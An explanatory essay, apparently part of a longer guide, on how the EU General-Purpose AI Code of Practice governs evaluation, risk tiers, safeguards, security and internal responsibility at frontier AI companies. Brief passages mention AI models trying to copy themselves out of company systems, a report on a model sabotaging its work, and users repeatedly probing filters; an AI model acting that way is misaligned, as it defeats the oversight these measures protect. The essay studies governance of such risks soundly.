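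GovAI's report attributes the problem to differences in methods, baselines and reporting formats. Suppose that in an uplift study 20% of beginners complete a laboratory task using only the internet, and 30% complete it with the model's help. A company can truthfully report an increase of either 10 percentage points or 50%. If a rival compares its model with textbooks instead of the internet, or tests biology graduates instead of beginners, the AI Office may learn almost nothing from the two results about which model is more dangerous. GovAI therefore recommends a standard format for reporting biological uplift.

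The second problem concerns trusted access programmes, in which a developer gives vetted users, such as vaccine researchers, abilities that it withholds from the public. GovAI finds that evaluations have mostly covered the public version of a model and have covered these programmes less consistently. A public version that refuses questions about dangerous viruses might be quite safe, but the trusted version may answer them. Its safety therefore depends on how well the developer checks its users and protects their accounts, which a test of the public version's refusals would not measure.

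The Code requires providers to tell the AI Office how risks and safeguards differ between the model versions they make available, and to give evaluators access to the least restricted version where appropriate. But it doesn't expressly require a separate biological evaluation of each trusted access programme.

The third problem GovAI identifies is that the AI Office knows little about how companies monitor biological risks, who hears about a worrying result and what happens next. The report makes nine recommendations. Its five priorities are to evaluate trusted access, set up processes for monitoring and escalation, report how well safeguards withstand misuse, link each capability threshold to a named response, and standardise how uplift is reported. Companies could follow some of these now, while others need new guidance or a revised Code.

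Safeguards are also difficult to compare. In a separate GovAI report, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, Sudarshan and Righetti (2026) found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how much stronger they should become as models improve.

GovAI has a professional interest in this work, because the AI Office is also its client. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organisation, announced in February that it and GovAI belong to a group that won an AI Office contract to monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The contract does not undermine the case for comparable results, which follows from the Code letting providers choose their own methods.

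### When a provider must bring in outside evaluators

Companies have an interest in finding their own models safe. Appendix 3.5 therefore requires signatories to have independent external evaluators, as well as their own teams, test the model. This testing is part of the full assessment cycle, so it normally happens before release. The evaluators must know the subject, have experience of testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. They are entitled to adequate access, time and resources, under the same rules as the company's own teams.

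There are two exceptions. The first is for a "similarly safe or safer model", which a provider compares with a reference model that already counts as safe. The provider must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that add no material risk. There must also be no other known difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

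For example, a company could probably skip the external tests for a smaller, cheaper version of its flagship model, but it could not skip them for a new flagship that is clearly better at hacking. The exception applies to each risk separately, so if the new flagship is no better at biology, it might need external tests only for cyber offence.

The reference model can have reached the market before the Code was published in July 2025, as long as the provider knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Such a model may never have gone through the Code's assessment, so a chain of exemptions could start from a model that no outsider had tested to the Code's standard. This matters less for the most advanced models, which usually outperform any model from 2025.

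The second exception applies when a provider cannot find qualified evaluators. The provider must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and have promptly notified any evaluators it identified. If it still fails to appoint any, it can go ahead without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is reasonable while there are few evaluators, but it can weaken the check on risks that few people know how to test.

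### Access and publication after release

Measure 3.5, which is separate from Appendix 3.5, covers research after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, along with both versions' chains of thought if available. Evaluators can use an online interface, work on the signatory's premises or hardware, or download the model. Signatories must publish their criteria for selecting evaluators. They do not have to provide this access for a similarly safe or safer model.

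The version with few safeguards lets evaluators tell whether a model is unable to do something or merely refuses to do it. Because this version is more dangerous, the provider can give fewer evaluators access to it and impose stricter security.

The provider may use the evaluators' results only to assess and limit systemic risk, and may not train its models on their tests without permission. It must not sue them or cut off their access in retaliation for testing or publishing. This protection applies only if evaluators follow the provider's published procedure for disclosing weaknesses and do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat.

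Under that procedure, the provider cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings. It can take longer only if this is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. The provider makes that judgement first, so it could use the exception to hold back embarrassing results. Appendix 3.5 sets no such limit on delays for evaluators whom a provider engages before release, so their right to publish depends more on their contracts.

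### Qualifications and independence

The conditions in Appendix 3.5 for an adequately qualified evaluator cover competence and confidentiality, but they do not settle how independent an evaluator is when the company whose model it tests also pays it. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to help the AI Office develop requirements for qualifications and independence. The call covered evaluators engaged by providers, not the scientific panel or experts the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations.

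The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the AI Office's report on a workshop held on 15 July. The office proposed a system for scoring evaluators, who should have expertise in the risk, skill in testing models, and freedom from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. Experts from 19 organisations took part. They were generally positive but raised concerns, and they suggested criteria for scoring financial and managerial independence.

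A score would let a provider check an evaluator before hiring it, and would make it harder to choose a friendly but unqualified one. The AI Office selected participants for their experience evaluating models or work on AI governance, so some of them will presumably be scored under the system they helped to shape. This was difficult to avoid because there are so few specialists. The AI Office describes the report as its current view, which it may change as the field develops.

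### Embedded evaluation

An outside evaluator who has four weeks with a finished model may learn little about how the company trained it or what happened in earlier tests. In November 2026, the AI Office invited proposals on a closer arrangement, called embedded evaluation, and announced an online workshop for January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes embedded evaluation as giving qualified, independent external evaluators "employee-like access" to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents so that they can assess systemic risks over an extended period.

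The call cites the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories want every frontier company to embed several evaluation organisations. They say no frontier company should own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it or make its pay depend on the findings. They also want evaluators to be able to speak directly to the company's board, and to have protection against retaliation and funding that continues after an unfavourable report.

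The main practical choices concern access, duration and redaction. The table compares the AI Office's questions with the Code's rules for ordinary external evaluators and the forum's demands.

| Choice | The Code's current rules | AI Evaluator Forum | Questions from the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Adequate for the test, including less restricted versions where appropriate | The same as for senior employees who do comparable work, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties | Should it include internal-only models, training data, logs, incident records and advance notice of new training methods? |
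| Duration | At least 20 business days suits most evaluations | No fixed period | Should it be continuous, fixed-term or periodic? |
| Redaction and delay | A limit of 30 business days on delaying or blocking publication after release, with exceptions | Time-limited redaction for intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety | On what grounds, and for how long? |

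Wide access lets evaluators find problems that a company has overlooked, but every extra person with access to an unreleased model is a possible security risk. Continuous access lets evaluators follow a model through training, but after a year in the same office they may start to see the company's problems as its staff do. The AI Office raises the possibility of rotating individual evaluators and requiring a "cooling-off" period between jobs.

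Redaction can change the meaning of a report. For example, "the safeguards worked in nine of ten tests" is reassuring only if the missing passage does not describe a serious failure in the tenth. The AI Office asks whether reports should indicate what the company removed and whether the removal affects the conclusions. This would be a modest but useful requirement, because readers would at least know when they could not rely on the published findings. The office has also asked who should settle disputes over the scope of an assessment and whether a regulator should grade the evaluators.

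Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, doubts that the forum's rules make evaluators independent. He criticises its separate standard, AEF-1, which the open letter cites as an example of suitable terms. He says its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator who hopes for a job, or just another invitation, has a reason to be lenient even if nobody pays for a favourable result.

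Bak-Coleman goes further and describes the resulting evaluations as clearly captured by the industry. Gaps in a standard do not prove that any particular evaluation was biased, but they would make it hard for readers to tell. A ban on payment for favourable findings would still leave evaluators hoping for future work. Cooling-off periods would reduce the influence of job prospects. Protecting evaluators' future access is harder, unless someone other than the company decides which evaluators return.

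### Disclosing the choices behind a test

Even an independent evaluator has to decide how to count ambiguous results. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes refused dangerous tasks during capability tests. OpenAI counted the refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks.

Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. Its score is 70% if refusals count as successes, 40% if they count as failures and 57% if they are left out. Counting refusals as successes, as OpenAI does, is the cautious way to measure danger, because it is more likely to overestimate the model's ability than to underestimate it. But a company that made a different choice could report a much lower figure for the same behaviour.

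Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life where such judgements arise. Providers would have to state what they decided at each point and why, but would remain free to make their own choices. The Office could then compare companies and question those whose decisions stood out. She would include release decisions, such as OpenAI's deployment of Astra although monitoring its reasoning had become less reliable.

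The Code already requires providers to describe, in their reports to the AI Office, how they scored each relevant evaluation and elicited the model's abilities. Details such as OpenAI's treatment of refusals belong in those reports. A common list would make the reports comparable, which the existing rule does not guarantee. Guidance from the network of AI institutes, published by UK AISI in 2026, likewise recommends attention to both the settings used to run a model and the criteria used to score it.

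Disclosure would be an easy improvement, particularly for biological evaluations, whose results GovAI found very hard to compare. It would not show which choice is right, and companies could give vague explanations. The AI Office would have to keep the list short enough for its staff to read the answers.

### Hungary's proposal for EU teams

Hungary would give outside experts in AI laboratories much more power. In October 2026, it published an informal discussion paper that proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. Bede (2026) reports in *Tanács Zoltán* that the experts could join the work while a company was still developing and testing a model. They could assess its risks and, if necessary, slow or stop development of models they considered dangerous.

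Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's science and technology minister, defended the idea in Brussels on 1 December. He pointed out that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had also called for independent outside experts in development and testing. But Tanács does not think companies' voluntary promises are enough, and wants governments to take over the initiative.

An embedded evaluator can report that a model is dangerous, but a member of FAST might be able to stop the work. This would address the main worry of critics of voluntary schemes, that a company will read an alarming report and carry on. Mistakes would also do more harm, since a team that wrongly stopped a project could delay the company by months. The EU would need clear criteria for intervening and a quick way to appeal.

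A voluntary code could not force an unwilling company to accept such a team, so the plan would presumably need new legislation. It would also need cooperation from companies that do much of their development in the United States, and enough specialists to staff teams at several laboratories at once. The AI Office's evaluation unit is small and could hardly spare them.

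## How a risk is judged acceptable or not

After estimating a risk, for example as a 3% chance per year of an attack that costs €200–600 million, a company must still decide whether to release the model. Commitment 4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* governs that decision. A signatory must set criteria for accepting risk, apply them to each identified risk and to the overall risk, and proceed only if all of these risks are acceptable.

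### Tiers and the safety margin

The usual criteria are systemic risk tiers, which are levels of increasing danger. A signatory defines them by what a model can do, and may add the model's propensities, risk estimates or other suitable metrics. Tiers must be measurable, so "dangerously good at hacking" would not qualify unless the signatory specified which test result counted as dangerous.

The company must define at least one tier higher than any the model has reached. This forces it to decide how it would respond to a more dangerous model before it has one to sell. The company's Safety and Security Framework must describe, in general terms, the safeguards that each tier would require, and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

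Signatories must use tiers for the four specified risks. For any other risk, they can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. For example, a company might accept the risk of discrimination only if its model's error rates for speakers of different dialects differed by no more than two percentage points.

The signatory then adds a safety margin, which must allow for the model improving after the assessment, the assessment having underestimated the model, and safeguards failing or users getting around them. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure. Anthropic's experience suggests that a figure would be hard to choose. An early version of its safety policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give a warning well before further scaling made a model dangerous. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish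 that buffer, and that it could not predict buffers confidently with its techniques. It replaced the requirement with informal estimates.

The Code doesn't explain how to combine separate risks into an overall one. Suppose a company accepts any risk below 1% a year, and its model has four independent risks of 0.8% each. Each risk passes when checked separately, but the chance that at least one of the harms occurs in a year is 1 − 0.992^4, or about 3.2%.

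### What happens if the risk is too high

If a signatory finds the risks unacceptable, or can reasonably foresee that they will soon become so, it must take measures to make them acceptable before it proceeds. It must hold the model back, restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment cycle.

The rule covers development and use as well as release, so a company cannot avoid it by restricting a dangerous model to its own staff. Recall works well for a model that runs on the company's own servers but does little for one that thousands of people have already downloaded, so the decision before publication matters much more for open models.

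### An invented example

The company, test and figures in this example are invented. The company with the strong coding model worries about attacks on hospitals. It has a test of 200 hacking tasks on realistic networks and defines three tiers for cyber offence.

| Tier | Test score | What the company requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 50% | Training to refuse harmful requests, and routine monitoring |
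| 2 | 50% to below 80% | Strong filters, with hacking functions only for vetted security firms |
| 3 | 80% or more | No release until the company has designed and tested new safeguards |

The model completes 84 tasks, or 42%, which would put it in Tier 1. The company then adds its error allowance:

- 7 percentage points for statistical uncertainty, based on a 95% confidence interval
- 5 points because outside testers have previously got better results from its models than its own staff did
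- 4 points for better tools that customers will probably have before the next assessment

The adjusted score is 42 + 7 + 5 + 4 = 58%, so the company treats the model as Tier 2. Adding up the allowances is cautious because it assumes that all the errors are in the same direction. If the company treated the errors as independent, the combined allowance would be √(7² + 5² + 4²), or about 9.5 points, and the model would still be in Tier 2 at 51.5%.

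The company now has to change its plan for a general release with Tier 1 safeguards. It limits the hacking functions to vetted security firms, adds filters and repeats the assessment. Its estimate of the annual chance of a hospital attack falls from 3% to 0.4%. It doubles that to 0.8% in case the safeguards work less well in practice than in tests. This is below its 1% limit, so it accepts this risk. It can release the model once it has also accepted the other risks and the overall risk.

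The result depends heavily on where the company set the boundary between the tiers. If Tier 2 had started at 60%, the same model with the same error allowance would have stayed in Tier 1 and gone on general release.

### Safety mitigations

Commitment 5 requires safeguards that are appropriate to the risk and to how the company distributes the model. The Code's examples include removing harmful material from the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and giving vetted users access first. They also include tools that help other people defend themselves, and ways to identify and monitor AI agents.

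Safeguards must withstand deliberate attack. If a filter stops 94% of disguised requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 times has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once. The company therefore also needs to notice repeated attempts and close the accounts behind them. Neither measure protects a model that people can download, because they can run it without the filter and may be able to train away its refusals.

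Staged access avoids some of these problems by limiting who can use the model at first, but many legitimate users also have to wait. Mondaq, a legal commentary site, cites Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model as an example of the approach the EU guidance suggests.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024), published shortly before the Code, surveyed 76 experts on 27 mitigations from the research literature. The experts specialised in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. Three measures had the most support: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, independent audits before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60% of the experts agreed that these were effective in each of the survey's four risk areas, and more than 40% included them in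 their preferred combination of measures.

The survey's top three measures are all in the Code in some form. But the survey measured opinion and could not show how much any measure reduces harm. The top three also work mainly by revealing problems, which someone still has to act on.

A good safeguard can also fail for a mundane reason. Anthropic introduced filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on conversations with its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Tests of how well the filters worked would not have revealed this gap. This is a good reason for the safety margin to cover safeguards that someone forgets to switch on, as well as those that attackers defeat.

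Assessments before release have also become harder to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but said this was becoming harder to establish with confidence and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. The experts in 2024 may well have been right to favour assessments before release, but an assessment that cannot confidently rule out a risk leaves much of the decision to the company.

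### Security mitigations

Safeguards on a company's own service do not stop someone who steals the model and runs it elsewhere. Commitment 6 therefore requires signatories to protect the model and its physical infrastructure until they publish its parameters or securely delete them.

Each signatory sets a Security Goal that specifies which attackers it intends to withstand. These must include outside groups without state backing, on the scale of the ten-person team described earlier. The Code assumes that such a group has major hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. The goal must also cover insiders, including disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. The company adds any other attackers it expects given what its models can do, such as foreign intelligence services.

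Appendix 4 lists the measures needed to meet the goal. Many are ordinary good practice, such as multi-factor authentication, software updates and email filters. Others are specific to AI:

- a register of every device and location that holds a copy of the parameters
- encryption of at least 256 bits for stored and transported parameters, as appropriate
- limits on how fast data can leave the interfaces that have access to the parameters
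- background checks on people who may be able to read or change them
- sandboxes, which are isolated environments that stop a model from reaching other systems

A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and can phase measures in as its models become more capable.

Signatories are exempt from applying Commitment 6 only to models whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. But the Code doesn't specify whether to compare the models overall or risk by risk. A closed model could be worse than an open one at most tasks and still be better at designing pathogens. It would be safer to compare the models on each relevant risk, because those differences determine whether a theft would matter.

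Under the exemption, one company's decision to publish a model can also end another company's security commitments for an older model. This is reasonable if the published model is more capable in every dangerous respect, because theft of the older model would then add little danger.

### Similarly safe or safer models

Under the exemptions described earlier, a provider whose model is no riskier than a safe reference model does not have to repeat every test for each new version. The provider still has to identify the model's risks and decide whether they are acceptable.

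The comparison needs its own safety margin, which must be wider if the provider knows little about the reference model or the benchmarks are imprecise. The comparison also depends on the reference model remaining safe. If researchers find, for example, that the reference model helps with cyberattacks far more than anyone had thought, the provider has six months to find another suitable reference model or complete the parts of the process it skipped. Six months is a long time for a model that is already on the market, although the general duty to reassess a model when its safety case fails may require the provider to act sooner.

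Gradual change is also a problem, because a provider can disregard small gains in capability when it compares models. If each new version served as the reference for the next, ten improvements of 2% would add up to about 22%, even though no single step looked important. The provider can avoid this by comparing every version with the last model that went through the full process, including outside testing.

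### How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set their levels

All three companies published new versions of their safety frameworks in 2026. OpenAI released its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May. It is the public summary of the company's framework under the Code and also serves as its framework under California's frontier AI law. Google DeepMind released its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. This policy is voluntary, and the company addresses additional legal requirements in separate documents.

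| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic's policy | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three tiers | Two thresholds, for known and for novel chemical or biological weapons | Critical levels and a lower "tracked" level |
| Cyber offence | Three tiers | No threshold | Critical level |
| Loss of control | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Thresholds for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and for automated research | Critical levels for automated AI research, and a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness |
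| Harmful manipulation | No tiers set out | No threshold | Critical level |

The blanks in Anthropic's column do not necessarily mean that it has broken the Code, because it also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, with tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, and sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic (2026) lists this framework as one of the documents it uses to meet the Code's requirement for a framework.

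OpenAI's gap on manipulation is harder to explain. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing beforehand. An influence campaign is indeed easier to detect in thousands of real accounts than in a laboratory. But the Code requires measurable tiers for all four specified risks, and Google's critical level for manipulation suggests that a company can at least try to define one. The full framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office may contain more detail than the public summary.

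#### Where the thresholds are

OpenAI and Anthropic set similar thresholds for biological weapons. OpenAI's Tier 2 begins when a model can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background create a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's lower threshold is significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Both companies' higher thresholds concern novel threats. Anthropic's covers models that could replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists for a well-funded team, and weapons whose effects could equal or exceed those of COVID-19.

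Both companies also use a fixed baseline. OpenAI measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is set against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This is better than comparing each model with the previous one, because a company that did so might never see a large increase if every new model were 10% more helpful than the last.

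In practice, a company often can't tell whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed one when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but judged that it did not reach the threshold for novel ones. Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to give a warning before a model reaches a critical level. These are all safety margins, but none of the companies expresses its margin as a general numerical rule.

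Some thresholds are difficult to make measurable, such as Anthropic's threshold for automated research. One of its tests is whether AI has doubled the rate of AI progress. If AI systems normally improve each year by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power, doubling the rate would produce two years' progress in one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation caused much of the acceleration, and the trend must point towards further acceleration. The company revised this threshold in April and again in July 2026, and admits that it has been difficult to put into practice.

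#### What each level requires

Anthropic has loosened the link between a threshold and its consequences. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, under the first version of its policy, the company would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. For novel biological weapons, for example, it recommends security at roughly level 4 on the five-level scale of RAND, a US research organisation. Anthropic itself plans to maintain protections at least as strong as those it already uses against known weapons, and to extend them to more uses.

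Those existing protections may also be narrower than the Code requires. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its "ASL-3" security standard was meant to stop, while the Code requires every Security Goal to cover insider threats. Anthropic would have to close any remaining gap in its compliance documents. By contrast, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that Google's new security standard for misuse builds on RAND's level 2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

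OpenAI's summary does not specify which safeguards apply to each tier, but its older *Preparedness Framework* does. OpenAI (2026) describes that framework as the foundation of its approach. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For "Critical" capabilities, it also requires safeguards during development.

Google accepts a model that has reached none of its levels. A model that has reached a level for misuse needs adequate security and, before external release, safeguards that make the remaining risk acceptable. Google can decide that weaker security than it recommends is adequate, for instance if it matches that of comparable models or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

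#### Comparing a model with its rivals

Google also considers what other public models can do. If a rival already offers the same capability with few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. Anthropic allows a similar argument, but its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve any decision that relies heavily on this argument. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI's 2025 update of its Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

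Considering only the risk that a company's own model adds can be sound for one company but fail for the industry as a whole. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and there is a 5% chance each year of a catastrophic attack as long as at least one of the models is available. Withdrawing a single model would not reduce that chance, so each company could truthfully say that its own model adds almost no risk, even though the public would still face the full 5%.

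Anthropic acknowledges the problem and argues that acting alone could make it worse. If careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose influence and the ability to do safety research at the frontier. This argument is serious where nobody can bind the other developers, but it is weaker in the EU, where the same law applies to every company that puts such a model on the market. Anthropic thinks the best solution would be for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate.

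Under Commitment 4, a company judges whether the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. The commitment does not mention competitors. A company could still use information about other models to estimate how much its own model helps an attacker, but it would find it harder to justify lowering its standards simply because a competitor had done so.

### Does each provider set its own standard?

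The differences between the companies lead to the main criticism of Commitment 4, which can be put as a short argument:

1. The AI Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks but does not specify how much risk may remain.
2. The Code requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, and lets each provider define what that means.
3. Each provider therefore sets the standard by which it is judged.

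Both premises are correct. In the invented example, nothing in the Code prevented the company from starting Tier 2 at 60% instead of 50%, or from accepting a 2% risk instead of 1%, and a company under commercial pressure has an obvious reason to choose the more convenient figure. But the conclusion goes too far, because the Code limits that choice in several ways.

Signatories must explain how using their criteria ensures that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. For each model, they must also give detailed reasons for accepting its risks, describe the safety margins, and identify foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. These requirements make it harder to change a threshold after a disappointing result, since a company that changes its framework must record how and why. But the Code doesn't define "acceptable", so it gives no fixed standard for judging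 a company's reasons. The invented company could plausibly defend a threshold of 60% by pointing out that skilled human hackers score 65%, or one of 50% by pointing out that beginners score 20%.

Companies must keep their frameworks at the state of the art, which the Code's glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology that "goes beyond best practice". A company therefore can't defend a weak framework by showing that its competitors have the same one. If one company develops a good test for manipulation, the others will find it harder to claim that none is possible. Still, this duty mostly improves methods. An excellent method might establish that the chance of a disaster is 1% a year, but it wouldn't settle whether that risk is acceptable.

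The remaining check on a company's judgement is the AI Office, which receives the unredacted framework and the report on each model. It can compare companies and ask why one accepts a risk that another rejects. Since following the Code does not prove compliance, the Commission could find that a company met its own criteria and still failed to mitigate a risk as Article 55 requires. But the Commission would have no official figure for acceptable risk to rely on, and a company that went to court could fairly ask where the law had set the limit.

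So providers write the first version of the standard, and the AI Office can reject it. How much freedom providers have in practice will depend on whether it does. If the office accepts every framework that is clearly written and well documented, the criticism will be largely right.

Putting a single numerical threshold in the law would have drawbacks. Aviation regulators can require catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to be extremely rare because engineers have decades of data on how parts fail. Nobody has comparable data on loss of control over AI, so a precise limit would encourage companies to produce exact estimates that meant very little. A fixed test score would also go out of date as models and tests changed.

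Severity is easier to define than probability. California's law sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's framework covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The AI Office could describe a few levels of harm and say how much evidence of safety it expects for each, without requiring every company to use the same tests. Companies would still have to estimate the probabilities, but they would have less freedom to decide which harms are tolerable.

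## Who is responsible inside the company, and what it reports

Commitment 8 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company, because whether a company judges its own risks honestly depends partly on who decides and who can object. Signatories also give the AI Office a Model Report for each model and a Safety and Security Framework that covers all their models.

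### The four responsibilities

Measure 8.1 lists four responsibilities. Companies can allocate them to suit their structure, but a company that follows the arrangement below is presumed under the Code to have met the measure. "Supervisory board" here means the people who oversee the executives, such as non-executive directors.

| Responsibility | Task | Who holds it | Relief for small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
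| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and limits systemic risk | A committee of the supervisory board, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body | One board member can take the main responsibility |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the work that creates the risks, such as the head of research or product, and managers below them | None |
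| Support and monitoring | Helping to manage the risks and checking how well this is done, including through risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research, product development or similar work | At least one executive has this task |
| Assurance | Giving the supervisory board evidence on whether the company's processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit team and outside help as appropriate | The board periodically reviews the processes itself |

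It can make sense to make the head of product responsible for a risk, even though she has much to gain from the release, because she can change the product, delay it or restrict who gets it. A risk officer without those powers could only object to the release.

Her conflict of interest is the reason for having a separate monitor. Suppose she has promised customers a coding model by 1 September, and in August it scores 49% on a hacking test where 50% would require stronger safeguards. Another week of testing with better tools might raise the score to 50%, so she has a reason to stop testing. A chief risk officer with no sales target has less reason to stop. Measure 8.3 of the Code supports this argument by calling for incentives and independence that encourage unbiased assessment, although the Code does not spell the argument out.

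The arrangement resembles the "three lines of defence", which *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes as best practice in industries such as finance and aviation. Operational managers are the first line, risk specialists the second and internal auditors the third.

The separation of roles is part of the presumption, so a company could combine the two roles and still argue that its responsibilities are clear, though it would need a good explanation. Even when the roles are separate, the chief risk officer can report to a chief executive who wants to release the product. The relief for small firms does not repeat the ban on combining roles, so a start-up's head of research could apparently monitor her own work.

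### What an internal auditor adds

External evaluators mostly test models, while an internal auditor can check whether the company follows its Framework. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance. Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around safeguards. Governance audits cost less, and they stay valid for longer because committees and approval procedures change less often than models.

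Audits of the surrounding systems cover matters such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. Such an audit might have caught the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters.

Any audit can fall behind new model releases. Gomez and colleagues cite a major release roughly every 110 days, so about three could fall between two annual audits. They suggest auditing different things at different intervals. They also see advantages in combining an internal chief auditor with outside specialists, since the company can then limit who sees its most sensitive information.

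In late 2025, researchers found little evidence that assurance at frontier companies covered governance or compliance with safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 0% for both audit and oversight because the framework mentioned no internal or external auditors and no risk committee on the board. It did describe separate risk teams with authority to intervene in product launches. The company may have had auditors it did not mention, but a signatory's Framework has to describe who holds each responsibility.

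Under Measure 8.2, the people responsible also need enough staff, money, information and computing power. A risk team is less independent if it has to ask the product team for computing time to repeat a test.

### The Commission's study of Commitment 8

On 28 October 2026, DG CNECT, the Commission's digital directorate, which includes the AI Office, published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The study addresses how to interpret Commitment 8 and what providers should prioritise. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification.

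The study uses the three usual methods of legal interpretation, which are based on the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also applies two general principles of EU law: proportionality, meaning that a burden should not exceed what its aim requires, and *effet utile*, meaning that a rule should have a practical effect. It relates the measures to best practice in other safety-critical industries. It recommends implementation priorities for each of the three measures and provides a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

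These methods can give different answers about, for example, whether a head of safety research can also be the executive who monitors systemic risk. The Code's literal wording seems to rule her out, because it gives "research" as an example of work the monitor must not run. But the ban concerns core business activities that may produce systemic risk, and safety research is supposed to reduce it. Given the rule's purpose, her appointment is easier to defend if her team only tests models than if it also trains the company's next flagship model. *Effet utile* would count against a different arrangement, in which the monitor runs no research but the head of product controls her budget.

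The checklist does not bind signatories, but a company that departs from it would be wise to prepare an explanation, given who published it.

### Staff who raise concerns

Measure 8.3 requires companies to promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code's examples include leaders who explain the Framework to staff, people who feel able to challenge decisions, and internal reports that lead to action. Companies can survey staff anonymously to find out whether they are comfortable raising concerns.

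Two of the examples concern whistleblowers. In one, the company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year. In the other, it does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities work-related information about systemic risks and reasonably believes it to be true. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, legal action and bad performance reviews.

The Code treats these as indicators of a healthy culture, not as separate duties. The EU's whistleblower directive, which the Code leaves intact, gives firmer protection. The Code's example clearly covers an engineer who uses the AI Office's whistleblower channel, but probably not one who gives the same information to a newspaper. The directive does protect people who go public, but only under certain conditions, such as an imminent danger to the public interest.

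### The Framework

The Framework describes in general terms how the company assesses and limits systemic risk. It sets out the risk tiers, the safeguards for each, when the company will run lighter tests, and who is responsible for what. It must also explain whether and how governments or other outsiders can influence a decision to proceed.

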